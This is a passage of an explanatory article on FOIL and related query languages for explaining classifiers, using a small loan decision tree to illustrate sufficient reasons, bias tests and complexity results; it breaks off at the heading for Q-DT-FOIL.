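# Pablo Barceló's query languages for explaining classifiers: FOIL and its successors

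## FOIL: asking questions about a classifier in first-order logic

FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) is a formal language for asking questions about a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. A user writes a question as a logical formula, and an algorithm works out whether the formula is true of the classifier. FOIL belongs to the formal branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to account for what machine-learning models do. In this branch, an explanation is a mathematical statement about the model that is either true or false. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) introduced FOIL in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* as a base for building richer languages.

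Pablo Barceló, one of the five authors, works on database theory and logic in computer science. According to *Pablo Barceló*, a profile page by the Chilean research agency ANID, he received his doctorate from Toronto in 2006 and has been a full professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile since 2019. Marcelo Arenas, the first author, is at the same university and comes from the same field. Bernardo Subercaseaux, another author, did a master's degree under Barceló and Jorge Pérez, then went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate.

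People in machine learning often call decision trees and linear models more interpretable than neural networks, usually without defining the word. The project began when Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed measuring interpretability by how the computation needed to answer a question about a single decision grows with the size of the model. If a question takes little computation for trees and a lot for neural networks, trees are more interpretable with respect to that question. The paper considers three questions: what is the smallest change to the input that would flip the answer, which few features are enough to fix the answer, and how many of the inputs that share certain features does the model accept?

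Trees beat neural networks on all three questions, which agrees with folklore. Neither trees nor linear models beat the other overall, because each class came out ahead on one question. The paper acknowledged that the ranking depends on which queries one picks, and that a more robust notion of interpretability would need an approach that does not depend on particular queries. In a keynote to database theorists the next year, *Explainability Queries for ML Models and its Connections with Data Management Problems*, Barceló (2021) argued from this that the field needed query languages. FOIL is the first of them. Researchers outside the group have also adopted the idea of measuring interpretability by computational complexity, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends it from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

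### Why a language

By 2021 researchers had proposed many ways of explaining a prediction, most with their own algorithm. Arenas and colleagues argue that none of these suits every use, and that a combination of several is often the best way to understand a model. So they want a declarative language, in which users state what they want to find out and the machine works out how to compute it, as database users have done for decades with SQL. In the lecture slides *A logical approach to model interpretability*, Arenas adds that explanation is better thought of as an interactive process. That seems right, because a loan officer who learns that a job and a house were enough for one applicant to be approved may next want to know whether anyone without a house is approved, and probably nobody has published an algorithm for exactly that question.

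A formula also has one precise meaning, so a correctly computed answer is a true statement about the model. Several well-known explanation techniques lack this guarantee, and their output can be inaccurate or need further explanation. But the loan officer may still be unable to read the formula or use the answer.

A query language appeals to theorists because they can prove theorems about it. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier analyses of interpretability, including the 2020 one, relied on a hand-picked list of queries, whereas a result about a language can cover every query in it. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language also helps in practice because, as in databases, a faster algorithm for one operator speeds up every query that uses it.

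The 2021 paper closes with a broader call for more symbolic interpretability tools. It says that interpretability is arguably about how far humans can understand what machines decide, and that symbolic tools are closer to how people reason about facts and situations. The paper doesn't test this argument. Its experiments measure running time, and finding out whether people understand a model better with FOIL than without it would take a different kind of study.

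### A loan classifier with four features

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a small decision tree. Each applicant has four yes-or-no features: x1, a stable job; x2, owns a house; x3, over 40; x4, no earlier default. The tree tests them in that order and stops as soon as it has an answer:

```
x1 = 0: reject
x1 = 1: x2 = 1: accept
        x2 = 0: x3 = 0: reject
                x3 = 1: x4 = 0: reject
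                        x4 = 1: accept
```

In other words, the tree accepts when x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)) hold.

An instance is a complete input, here a list of four zeros and ones. For example, (1,0,1,1) represents someone who has a job and no house, is over 40 and has no earlier default. The tree accepts five of the 2⁴ = 16 instances. A partial instance may leave some features undefined, marked ⊥, so (1,0,⊥,⊥) represents an applicant known only to have a job and no house. Each position can be 0, 1 or ⊥, so there are 3⁴ = 81 partial instances, including the 16 complete ones. Replacing every ⊥ with 0 or 1 produces a completion, so (1,0,⊥,⊥) has four completions.

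FOIL has two basic predicates over these 81 objects. Pos(x) is true when x is a complete instance and the model accepts it. Subsumption, written x ⊆ y, is true when y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1,0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,0,1,⊥) is true, but (1,0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,⊥,⊥) is false because the two disagree about the house. Everything else is ordinary first-order logic: "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "exactly when" (↔), equality, and the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀), which range over all partial instances.

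This vocabulary has no terms for nodes or branches, so any two models that accept the same applicants satisfy the same formulas, even if one is a tree and the other a neural network.

With four features, one could evaluate any formula by going through all 81 partial instances. But the domain triples with every added feature, and at 20 features it has about 3.5 billion members. The group later tested its tools on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. If every pixel is black or white, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ partial instances, or about 10³⁷⁴. The full domain defines what a formula means, but it is too large for any algorithm to list. A practical algorithm has to get its answer from the tree itself, which may have only 500 leaves even when it classifies MNIST images.

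### Building the questions

Does the tree accept anyone with a job and no house? In FOIL:

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (1,0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ x)

This is true, and (1,0,1,1) is the only witness. Strictly speaking, a FOIL formula contains no particular instances. The formula is φ(u) = ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x), and the user supplies (1,0,⊥,⊥) as the value of u. The same formula therefore works for every question of this form.

The opposite question, whether the tree rejects anyone, has a trap in it. The obvious attempt, ∃y ¬Pos(y), is true of every model, including one that accepts everybody, because Pos is false of anything with a ⊥ in it. One first needs a way to say that an instance is complete:

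Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y)

A partial instance is full when no other partial instance extends it. For example, (1,0,1,1) is full, but (1,0,⊥,⊥) is not, because (1,0,1,⊥) extends it. The right formula is therefore ∃y (Full(y) ∧ ¬Pos(y)), which has eleven witnesses on the loan tree.

With Full in hand one can state that a partial instance already settles the matter:

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

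This means the model accepts every completion of x. AllNeg(x), which means the model rejects every completion, is the same formula with ¬Pos(y) at the end.

AllPos is true of (1,1,⊥,⊥), because the tree accepts all four completions. AllNeg is true of (0,⊥,⊥,⊥), because nobody without a job gets a loan. Neither predicate is true of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), which specifies only that the applicant has a job, because the tree accepts five of its eight completions and rejects the other three.

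These two predicates lead to the central notion in this line of work. A sufficient reason for an instance is a part of it that fixes the model's answer whatever the other features are:

SR(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))

Here x is the applicant and y the proposed reason. The 2026 paper calls the same thing a weak abductive explanation. Applicant (1,1,1,1) has five sufficient reasons, and one of them is (1,1,1,1) itself, since every instance is trivially a sufficient reason for itself. To get rid of padding, one demands that no feature can be dropped:

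MinimalSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z ((z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x,z)) → z = y)

Two of the five remain. The first is (1,1,⊥,⊥), someone with a job and a house. If we leave the house unspecified, the person could be (1,0,0,0), whom the tree rejects. If we leave the job unspecified, the person could have no job, and the tree rejects everyone without one. The second is (1,⊥,1,1), someone over 40 with a job and a clean record.

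That second reason does not correspond to any branch of the tree, because it covers (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), which end up at different leaves. A branch can also test features that the explanation does not need. For the rejected applicant (1,0,0,1), the branch tests job, house and age, which suggests the reason (1,0,0,⊥). But (⊥,0,0,⊥) is already sufficient, because the tree rejects everyone who has no house and is not over 40, whether or not they have a job.

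A sufficient reason is minimum when no other sufficient reason for the same instance uses fewer features, which is a stronger condition than being minimal. For (1,1,1,1), only (1,1,⊥,⊥) is minimum, with two features rather than three. Barceló and colleagues had studied minimum sufficient reasons in 2020, reasoning that a reason with fewer features carries more information about the decision. FOIL can define minimal sufficient reasons, as above, but the group later proved that no FOIL formula defines minimum ones. This limitation shaped the languages that followed.

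### A test for bias

The same ingredients give a simple check for discrimination. Suppose the law forbids the bank to consider age (x3), which makes it a protected feature. Arenas and colleagues use Darwiche and Hirth's definition, under which a decision is biased if changing only protected features would reverse it.

To write this in FOIL one must express that two applicants agree on x1, x2 and x4, and the language has no direct way to refer to a single feature. The solution is to pass in two partial instances as parameters, u = (0,0,⊥,0) and v = (1,1,⊥,1), which define exactly the unprotected features:

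Match(x,y,u,v) = ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y))

Among the values of z are (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), which x subsumes exactly when x1 = 1, and (⊥,0,⊥,⊥), which x subsumes exactly when x2 = 0. If x and y subsume the same ones, they agree on every unprotected feature. Age never enters, because neither u nor v defines it. The query is then:

BiasedDecision(x,u,v) = Full(x) ∧ ∃y (Full(y) ∧ Match(x,y,u,v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y)))

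On the loan tree, the formula is true of applicant (1,0,1,1), because the tree accepts this applicant but rejects (1,0,0,1), who differs only in being younger. The formula is also true of (1,0,0,1), but of none of the other 14 applicants. Putting ∃x in front of the formula turns it into a test of the whole model, and this tree fails that test.

The paper includes this definition only as an example and warns that it misses many other forms of bias. For example, a bank that replaced the age test with a test on the length of the applicant's credit history would pass, even if the new feature tracked age almost perfectly.

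### What FOIL leaves out

Arenas and colleagues deliberately kept the logic small to make its computational complexity easier to analyse. They left out two things that would matter to its users.

FOIL handles only binary features, but real data includes numbers such as ages and incomes. For decision trees, preprocessing mostly solves this problem. A tree that tests only whether age is at most 16 and whether it is at most 24 cannot distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so intervals can replace exact ages. The query may add thresholds. If the user asks about people aged at most 18, there are four intervals to distinguish, which the FOIL prototype encodes with four binary features. A naive conversion can make the tree exponentially larger. The prototype avoids this by producing a binary decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches may rejoin.

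FOIL's lack of counting is a more fundamental limitation. SHAP, one of the most prominent explanation methods, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the model's answer. Computing these scores requires knowing, for every subset of the features, how many accepted instances agree with the applicant on that subset. For (1,1,1,1) and the subset containing only x1, that number is five. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, the SHAP scores for (1,1,1,1) are about 0.43 for the job, 0.14 for the house and 0.06 each for age and record. A FOIL formula is either true or false, so it cannot return such a number. Barceló and his coauthors say that expressing SHAP would take a counting operator and some form of recursion to run through the subsets.

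FOIL cannot express this question, even though the answer can be computed efficiently, at least for decision trees. The Barceló keynote that called for query languages also presented a polynomial-time result on SHAP scores for a class of Boolean circuits that covers decision trees.

### The terms for computing cost

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take very long, but checking a proposed one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every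 problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The related class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short certificate, and #P contains the problems of counting certificates.

The 2020 results of Barceló and colleagues involve most of these classes. A perceptron here is a linear model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network.

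| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes flip the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this partial instance a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

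The problem in the second row can be solved for a perceptron by ranking the features by how strongly they push towards the answer and testing whether the top k suffice. For a tree, a candidate reason is easy to check, because one only has to see whether all the leaves still reachable have the same label, but the number of candidates makes the problem hard. For a neural network, even the check is hard, because one must rule out that any of exponentially many completions changes the answer. The problem then has the form "there is a partial instance such that for all completions …", and this alternation of quantifiers puts it in Σ₂ᵖ.

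Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes. The first level, NP, allows a single "there is", and each further switch between "there is" and "for all" adds a level. Researchers commonly believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below. FOIL formulas can alternate ∃ and ∀ any number of times, so the whole hierarchy is relevant to the complexity of evaluating them.

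An NP-hard problem may still be solvable in practice. A SAT solver is a program that either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Modern solvers can handle industrial problems with millions of variables in a few seconds (Yang, Shaw and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining SAT Solving Using Causal Reasoning*), though this is not guaranteed for any given problem. The way one translates a problem into the solver's input format routinely changes the running time by several orders of magnitude (Subercaseaux, 2026, *SAT Encodings*).

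Theorists idealise the solver as an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Pᴺᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by calling this oracle. In practice, each call is one run of a SAT solver. Under the usual assumptions, problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ or any class above it are not in Pᴺᴾ.

The group measures the cost of evaluating queries by data complexity, a convention from databases in which the query stays fixed and only the model and the instances vary. Arenas and colleagues argue that Pᴺᴾ is a reasonable target on that measure, because some explanation tasks are NP-hard in any language and the tree-based models that people want explained are often of moderate size compared with a large database.

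## How hard FOIL queries are to answer

Arenas and colleagues measure how hard a FOIL query is to answer by defining an evaluation problem for each query and each class of models. The input is a model from the class and a partial instance for each parameter of the query, and the task is to decide whether the query is true of them. The query is fixed, so its length counts as a constant.

The difficulty of answering a FOIL query depends on both the query and the class of models. For example, the query ∃x Pos(x) is true if the model accepts at least one input. If the model is a decision tree, answering the query means looking for an accepting leaf. If the model is a list of logical clauses, the same query is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

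Besides trees, the 2021 paper studies ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs). In an OBDD, branches may rejoin, but every path tests the features in the same order, whereas a tree may use different orders on different branches. Neither class contains the other, and translating a model from one class to the other can make it exponentially larger. The loan tree belongs to both, since it tests job, house, age and record in that order on every branch.

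### A hard question about a simple tree

Suppose a bank knows part of an application and wants to know whether the applicant could turn out to be safely accepted, meaning that no change to a single feature would flip the decision. In FOIL:

Stable(y) = ∀z (Diff(y,z) → (Pos(y) ↔ Pos(z)))

ψ(x) = ∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y))

Diff(y,z) means that y and z are complete instances that differ in exactly one feature. FOIL can define Diff because two different complete instances differ in exactly one feature if and only if deleting one feature from each can leave the same partial instance. On the loan tree, ψ is false for every x, because everyone the tree accepts has a job and would be rejected without it.

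Arenas and colleagues prove that evaluating ψ is NP-hard on decision trees and on OBDDs. They show how to turn any satisfiability problem in 3-CNF into a question about the stability of a tree. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Here is one with two clauses:

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r)

The tree for this formula has five features: p, q, r and one selector per clause, s1 and s2.

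```
s1 = 0: accept if p or q or r is 1, otherwise reject
s1 = 1: s2 = 0: accept if p or q or r is 0, otherwise reject
        s2 = 1: accept
```

Each "accept if" stands for a small subtree with three tests. Whether ψ is true of (1,1,⊥,⊥,⊥), where both selectors are 1 and p, q and r are open, depends only on stability, because the tree accepts every completion. Flipping p, q or r changes nothing, because the selectors still lead to the last line. Flipping s1 to 0 makes the tree test the first clause, and it then accepts only if p, q and r satisfy that clause. Flipping s2 does the same for the second clause. A completion is therefore stable exactly when its values for p, q and r satisfy both clauses.

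For example, (1,1,1,1,1) is unstable because flipping s2 leads to the second clause, which fails when all three variables are 1. But (1,1,1,0,0) is stable, and p = 1, q = 0, r = 0 satisfies the formula. The tree has one selector and one small subtree per clause, so its size grows only in proportion to the formula. A fast algorithm for evaluating ψ would therefore give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. Because the tree tests its features in a fixed order, the same construction also works for OBDDs.

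The query is no harder than NP, though, because one can check a proposed completion by running the tree on it and each of its neighbours. A single call to a SAT solver is therefore enough.

Decision trees are usually called easy to interpret because a person can follow the branch that led to a decision. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns questions about many possible inputs at once, where following branches one by one may not help. Barceló and colleagues had already found in 2020 that looking for a small sufficient reason is NP-complete on trees. The stability query is another natural question that is hard on trees, and its formula is short. Arenas and colleagues conclude that the folklore about interpretable trees is less robust than it sounds. That seems fair, though NP-hardness describes how running time grows in the worst case.

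### Queries with one kind of quantifier

The formula ψ holds if there is a completion whose neighbours all have some property, so it mixes "there is" with "for all". Formulas that don't mix the two are easier to evaluate. The fragment ∃FOIL contains the formulas with no ∀ and with no ∃ under a negation, and ∀FOIL contains those with no ∃ and with no ∀ under a negation. Arenas and colleagues prove that every query in either fragment takes polynomial time to evaluate on trees and OBDDs.

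For an ∃FOIL query, the algorithm goes through every combination of facts about which variables are accepted instances and which subsume which. The number of combinations depends only on the query. The algorithm discards any combination that is inconsistent or makes the query false, and for each of the others it tries to build partial instances that fit. If x must not be subsumed by y, the algorithm tries each feature in turn as the one that prevents subsumption. If x must be an accepted instance, the algorithm prunes the branches that contradict the values chosen so far and picks any accepting leaf that remains. For (1,0,⊥,⊥) on the loan tree, pruning leaves only the tests of age and record, with one accepting leaf below them.

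The running time is polynomial, but the power of n grows with the number of variables in the query, so a query with ten variables could take too long to answer in practice.

∃FOIL is also too weak for many explanations, because it cannot express that an instance is complete. Suppose some ∃FOIL formula defines Full, and take a model that has one feature and rejects every instance. The formula is true of (0). Now add a second feature and let the model still reject every instance. The partial instances (⊥,⊥), (0,⊥) and (1,⊥) stand in the same relations to one another as (⊥), (0) and (1) did. An existential formula that is true stays true when more objects are added, so this one is true of (0,⊥), which is not complete.

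### Adding Full, AllPos and AllNeg

The larger fragment ∃FOIL+ keeps the restriction on quantifiers but adds Full, AllPos and AllNeg as built-in predicates. Its universal counterpart, ∀FOIL+, can express both sufficient reasons and minimal sufficient reasons. An algorithm for one fragment also works for the other, since one can negate the query and reverse the answer.

Arenas and colleagues show that the cost of the whole fragment comes down to two queries. For any class of models, all of ∃FOIL+ takes polynomial time if and only if these two do:

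PartialAllPos(x,y,z) = ∃u (x ⊆ u ∧ AllPos(u) ∧ ∃v (y ⊆ v ∧ u ⊆ v) ∧ ∃w (z ⊆ w ∧ u ⊆ w))

and PartialAllNeg, which has AllNeg in place of AllPos. The formula looks arbitrary, but it encodes a simple problem. The parameter x fixes some features. If y has a 1 and z has a 0 at some other feature, u must leave that feature undefined, because a 0 would clash with y and a 1 would clash with z. The remaining features are free. So the question is whether one can choose the free features in such a way that the model accepts whatever values the open ones take.

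On the loan tree, suppose the applicant has a job, the house feature must stay open, and age and record are free. The answer is yes, because (1,⊥,1,1) guarantees a loan. If age must stay open too, the answer is no, because a young applicant without a house is rejected even with a clean record.

For a perceptron with weights wᵢ and threshold t, one inequality settles the matter:

Σ (fixed) wᵢeᵢ + Σ (open) min(0, wᵢ) + Σ (free) max(0, wᵢ) ≥ t

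Here eᵢ is the value of a fixed feature. Each open feature contributes its worst case and each free feature its best case. This works because the amount a feature adds to a perceptron's total doesn't depend on the other features. For example, a perceptron with weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 and threshold 5 accepts the same applicants as the loan tree. When the house is open and age and record are free, the sum is 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5, which reaches the threshold. When age is open as well, the sum is 4, which is below the threshold.

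A tree can apply a different test on every branch, so a choice that helps on one branch may hurt on another. This makes both test queries NP-hard on trees and OBDDs. For the two clauses from before, the tree can start with a feature s, where s = 0 leads to the first clause and s = 1 to the second. If s is left open and p, q and r are free, a choice that guarantees acceptance has to satisfy both clauses, so finding one amounts to solving the satisfiability problem. For more clauses, the proof puts a complete binary tree of open features on top, with one clause below each leaf.

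A fragment counts as hard if it contains even one hard query, so many of its other queries may be easy. For example, every ∃FOIL query belongs to ∃FOIL+ but still takes polynomial time on trees. Checking that a sufficient reason is minimal is also easy on a tree, because it only requires deleting each feature in turn and testing whether the rest still suffice.

Some FOIL queries are hard to answer for perceptrons too. Arenas and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a perceptron is biased in the earlier sense, meaning that changing only protected features flips some decision. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target k. Their perceptron has one unprotected feature for each number, weighted by that number, plus a single protected feature with weight 1. Its threshold is k + 1, so the protected feature changes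 the decision only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly k. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8, the threshold is 9, and choosing 3 and 5 gives 8 without the protected feature and 9 with it. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for perceptrons with small whole-number weights.

The same bias question is easy to answer on a tree, by looking for an accepting leaf and a rejecting leaf whose branches agree on every unprotected feature they both test. So, as in the 2020 comparison, neither trees nor perceptrons are simply the more interpretable class.

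### Diagrams that stay narrow

Restricting the model instead of the query can also make FOIL queries easier to answer. An OBDD is complete if every path tests every feature, and its width is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. Arenas and colleagues prove that every FOIL query, with any mixture of quantifiers, can be answered in polynomial time on complete OBDDs whose width stays below a fixed bound.

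A narrow diagram has only a few states to distinguish at each point as it reads an instance. The loan rule needs width 3, because at any point the applicant is already accepted, already rejected or still undecided. A rule that accepts anyone with at least three of n qualifications needs width 4, however large n is, because the only states are zero, one, two or at least three qualifications so far.

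The proof adds a third edge for ⊥ to each node and builds one diagram that reads all the query's variables together, one feature at a time. It then removes the quantifiers one by one. Each removal can increase the width from w to 2ʷ, so a bound of 10 becomes 1,024 after one quantifier and a 309-digit number after two. These bounds are constants in the theorem, but they are so large that it has little practical use for queries with several quantifiers.

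The table lists the 2021 results. "NP-hard" for a set of queries means at least one query in it is NP-hard, and a blank means the paper states no result.

| Queries | Decision trees | OBDDs | Perceptrons | Complete OBDDs of bounded width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃FOIL | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ∃FOIL+ | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Stability query ψ | NP-hard | NP-hard | | polynomial |
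| All of FOIL | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |

### Beyond the reach of a SAT solver

FOIL queries on decision trees can be harder to answer than "NP-hard" suggests. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on decision trees is hard for that level. They also show that each query stays within some level, because it has a fixed number of quantifiers and everything after them is easy to check.

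The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, which put "there is" and "for all" in front of the variables of an ordinary logical formula. An example is ∃p ∀q ∃r, followed by the two clauses from before. This formula is true because if p = 1, then r = 0 works whatever q is. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard hard problem for the levels of the hierarchy. Satisfiability alone is trivial for decision trees, which raises the question of whether these problems stay hard when a tree replaces the clauses.

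They do, again because of the selector tree. We add the selectors in a final "for all" block and ask whether ∃p ∀q ∃r ∀s1 ∀s2 the tree accepts. The tree must accept for every setting of the selectors, including those that expose the first clause and those that expose the second. The quantified statement is therefore true exactly when the original formula is.

The last step is to write this in FOIL, whose quantifiers range over partial instances rather than single features. Much as in the bias test, the user passes in a partial instance for each block of variables that defines exactly the features in that block. The query is true when there is a partial instance defining the features of the first block such that, for every partial instance defining those of the second block, and so on, the model accepts the instance that they form together.

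One detail in the paper's appendix is wrong. The construction starts from clause formulas whose last block of quantifiers is "for all". Such a block adds no difficulty, because each clause can be checked separately, so the construction proves hardness one level lower than stated. The theorem still holds, because starting from a formula with more blocks gives hardness at the stated level.

This is a more serious obstacle to using SAT solvers than the 2021 result. The stability query needs one call to a solver. A query with more alternations may need a separate search for each candidate that the previous quantifier allows, and there can be exponentially many candidates. So, under the usual assumptions, some FOIL queries cannot be answered with a polynomial number of calls. Arenas and colleagues repeat the theorem in *ExplAIner* and give it as one of two reasons for replacing FOIL, the other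 being that FOIL cannot define minimum sufficient reasons. Few users would ask anything like the artificial queries in the proof, but a system meant to answer every FOIL query has to handle them too.

### The 2021 prototype

Arenas and colleagues also built a program that evaluates purely existential and purely universal FOIL queries. They tested it on 24 decision trees they had trained on random data, with 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. They ran 60 random queries, each with one to four quantified variables, five times on each tree. On a cheap computer with 2 GB of memory, the mean time was 0.213 seconds and no case took more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time most.

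The tree sizes are realistic, since the best trees on standard data sets rarely have more than 1,000 nodes. The random queries are less realistic, because a random formula may be true or false for trivial reasons. A second test used about 20 handwritten queries on a tree with up to 400 leaves, trained on data about school students' performance. One query checked whether the model could predict good final grades for a student who drinks a lot during the week. Each query took less than a second. The program answered only yes or no, so a "yes" came without an example of such a student, though the authors planned to add examples.

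The student data contain numbers, which the program has to turn into binary features. For the four age intervals in the earlier example, the construction in the paper's appendix needs three binary features, one for each of the thresholds 16, 18 and 24, although the number in the main text is four. The position of the first 1 gives the interval, and three zeros mean over 24. A 17-year-old's features start with 0, 1, and a 19-year-old's are 0, 0, 1. The condition "at most 18" becomes "the first two features are not both 0", which FOIL can express with subsumption.

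A test such as "age at most 24" in the tree becomes a short chain of tests on these features, so the resulting diagram may test the same feature twice on one path. In general, when diagrams can repeat tests, a path can require a feature to be both 0 and 1, and even finding an accepted instance becomes NP-hard. The fast algorithm still works here because every path through the new diagram corresponds to a consistent path in the original tree.

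These timings are consistent with the hardness results. The test queries used one kind of quantifier, and the group had already proved that such queries can be answered in polynomial time on trees. The stability query mixes quantifiers, so the experiments don't show how long it would take.

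## The 2024 query languages for decision trees

Arenas and colleagues published *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* at KR 2024, a conference on knowledge representation in Hanoi. They set two requirements for a practical explanation language. It must express the kinds of explanation people use in practice, including combinations of them and preferences about which features an explanation contains. Answering a query must also require only a small number of calls to a SAT solver, though it need not take polynomial time.

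FOIL meets neither requirement: it cannot define minimum sufficient reasons, and some of its queries would take too many calls.

### Why FOIL cannot compare sizes

Suppose a tree's features form two blocks, A with n features and B with p features, and the tree accepts an instance if every feature in A is 1 or every feature in B is 1. The loan tree has this form for applicants with a job, where A is the house and B is age and record. The instance with 1 everywhere has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, "all of A" and "all of B". "All of B" is a minimum sufficient reason if p = n, because the two are the same size, but not if p = n + 1, because "all of A" then uses one feature fewer. A FOIL formula for minimum sufficient reasons would therefore have to be true of "all of B" in the tree with p = n and false of it in the tree with p = n + 1.

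Arenas and colleagues show that no formula does this for every n, using a standard tool from logic, the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game. In each round, one player, the spoiler, picks a partial instance for either tree, and the other, the duplicator, picks one for the other tree. After k rounds, the duplicator wins if the picks for the two trees match in which ones are accepted instances and which ones subsume which others. If the duplicator can always win, no formula with quantifiers nested at most k deep distinguishes the trees.

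In block A, the duplicator copies the spoiler. In block B, one tree has an extra feature, which the duplicator has to hide. Each pick splits the features of B into at most three groups (those set to 0, those set to 1 and those left undefined), and later picks split these groups further. The duplicator copies every split exactly, except that the largest part of the group with the extra feature has one more feature in one tree than in the other. That part contains at least a third of its group, so if n is at least 3ᵏ, the group with the extra feature is still non-empty in both trees after k rounds. Subsumption and acceptance depend only on which groups are non-empty, so the duplicator wins.

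A formula with quantifiers nested three deep therefore fails once the blocks have 27 features. A deeper formula can count further, and some FOIL formula works for trees with only four features, but no single formula works for trees of every size.

### A predicate for counting features

The repair is a new predicate. x ≼ y is true when y defines at least as many features as x, and x ≺ y is true when y defines more. For example, (1,1,⊥,⊥) ≺ (1,⊥,1,1), although neither subsumes the other. Minimum sufficient reasons are now easy to define:

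MinimumSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬SR(x,z))

The language still needs ⊆, because ≼ cannot replace it. Swapping (⊥,0,0,0) with (0,0,0,⊥) keeps every statement about ≼ true, since both define three features. The swap does not preserve ⊆, because (⊥,⊥,0,0) is subsumed by (⊥,0,0,0) but not by (0,0,0,⊥).

Formulas that use only ⊆ and ≼ are about partial instances, not the model. One example is Cons(x,y) = ∃z (x ⊆ z ∧ y ⊆ z), which is true when x and y don't contradict each other. Arenas and colleagues call these formulas atomic and use them as building blocks. They state that each one takes polynomial time to evaluate, even though its quantifiers range over all partial instances.

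The theorem is correct, but its proof in the 2024 appendix is wrong. The proof assumes that once n is large enough, the truth of an atomic formula without parameters no longer depends on n. But a formula with both ⊆ and ≼ can express that two partial instances divide the features between them and define equally many, which is possible only when n is even. In *ExplAIner*, Arenas and colleagues give a different proof that avoids this problem. They translate each formula into a statement about how many features have each combination of values, using only addition and comparison of whole numbers. Such statements can be evaluated in polynomial time.

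Adding ≼ to FOIL makes the language more expressive but no easier to evaluate. The three languages in the 2024 paper therefore also restrict how a formula may quantify over partial instances when it refers to the model.

### DT-FOIL: quantifying over the tree

Each node of a decision tree corresponds to a partial instance that records the answers on the path to it. The loan tree has nine nodes, including the root (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥) and five leaves. In DT-FOIL, quantifiers outside atomic formulas are guarded, meaning that each ranges only over the nodes or only over the accepting leaves. For each guarded quantifier, an algorithm can try all nine nodes instead of all 81 partial instances. Every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time.

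This is enough to define AllPos: every leaf that is consistent with x must be an accepting leaf. For x = (1,⊥,1,1), the check goes as follows:

| Leaf | Decision | Consistent with (1,⊥,1,1)? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) | reject | no, the job differs |
| (1,1,⊥,⊥) | accept | yes |
| (1,0,0,⊥) | reject | no, the age differs |
| (1,0,1,0) | reject | no, the record differs |
| (1,0,1,1) | accept | yes |

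Both consistent leaves accept, so AllPos is true. If we delete the record from x, the leaf (1,0,1,0) becomes consistent too, and AllPos is false.

The earlier definition of a sufficient reason works unchanged in DT-FOIL because AllPos and AllNeg are available. DT-FOIL can also express that a set of features determines the model's classification of every input. Arenas and colleagues call such a set a determinant feature set. The formula compares every accepting leaf with every rejecting leaf and requires that no choice of values for those features is consistent with both. On the loan tree, only the full set of four features is determinant, because each feature affects the classification of some applicant.

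In FOIL, a formula has the same truth value on any two trees that accept the same applicants. DT-FOIL gives up this attractive property, because its formulas can depend on the trees' nodes, which may differ. The guards also limit the language to decision trees, a restriction that the group had removed by 2025.

DT-FOIL cannot express minimum sufficient reasons either, unless P = NP. Checking whether a given reason is minimum is coNP-complete on trees, whereas every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time.

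### Q-DT-FOIL: checking is easier than finding

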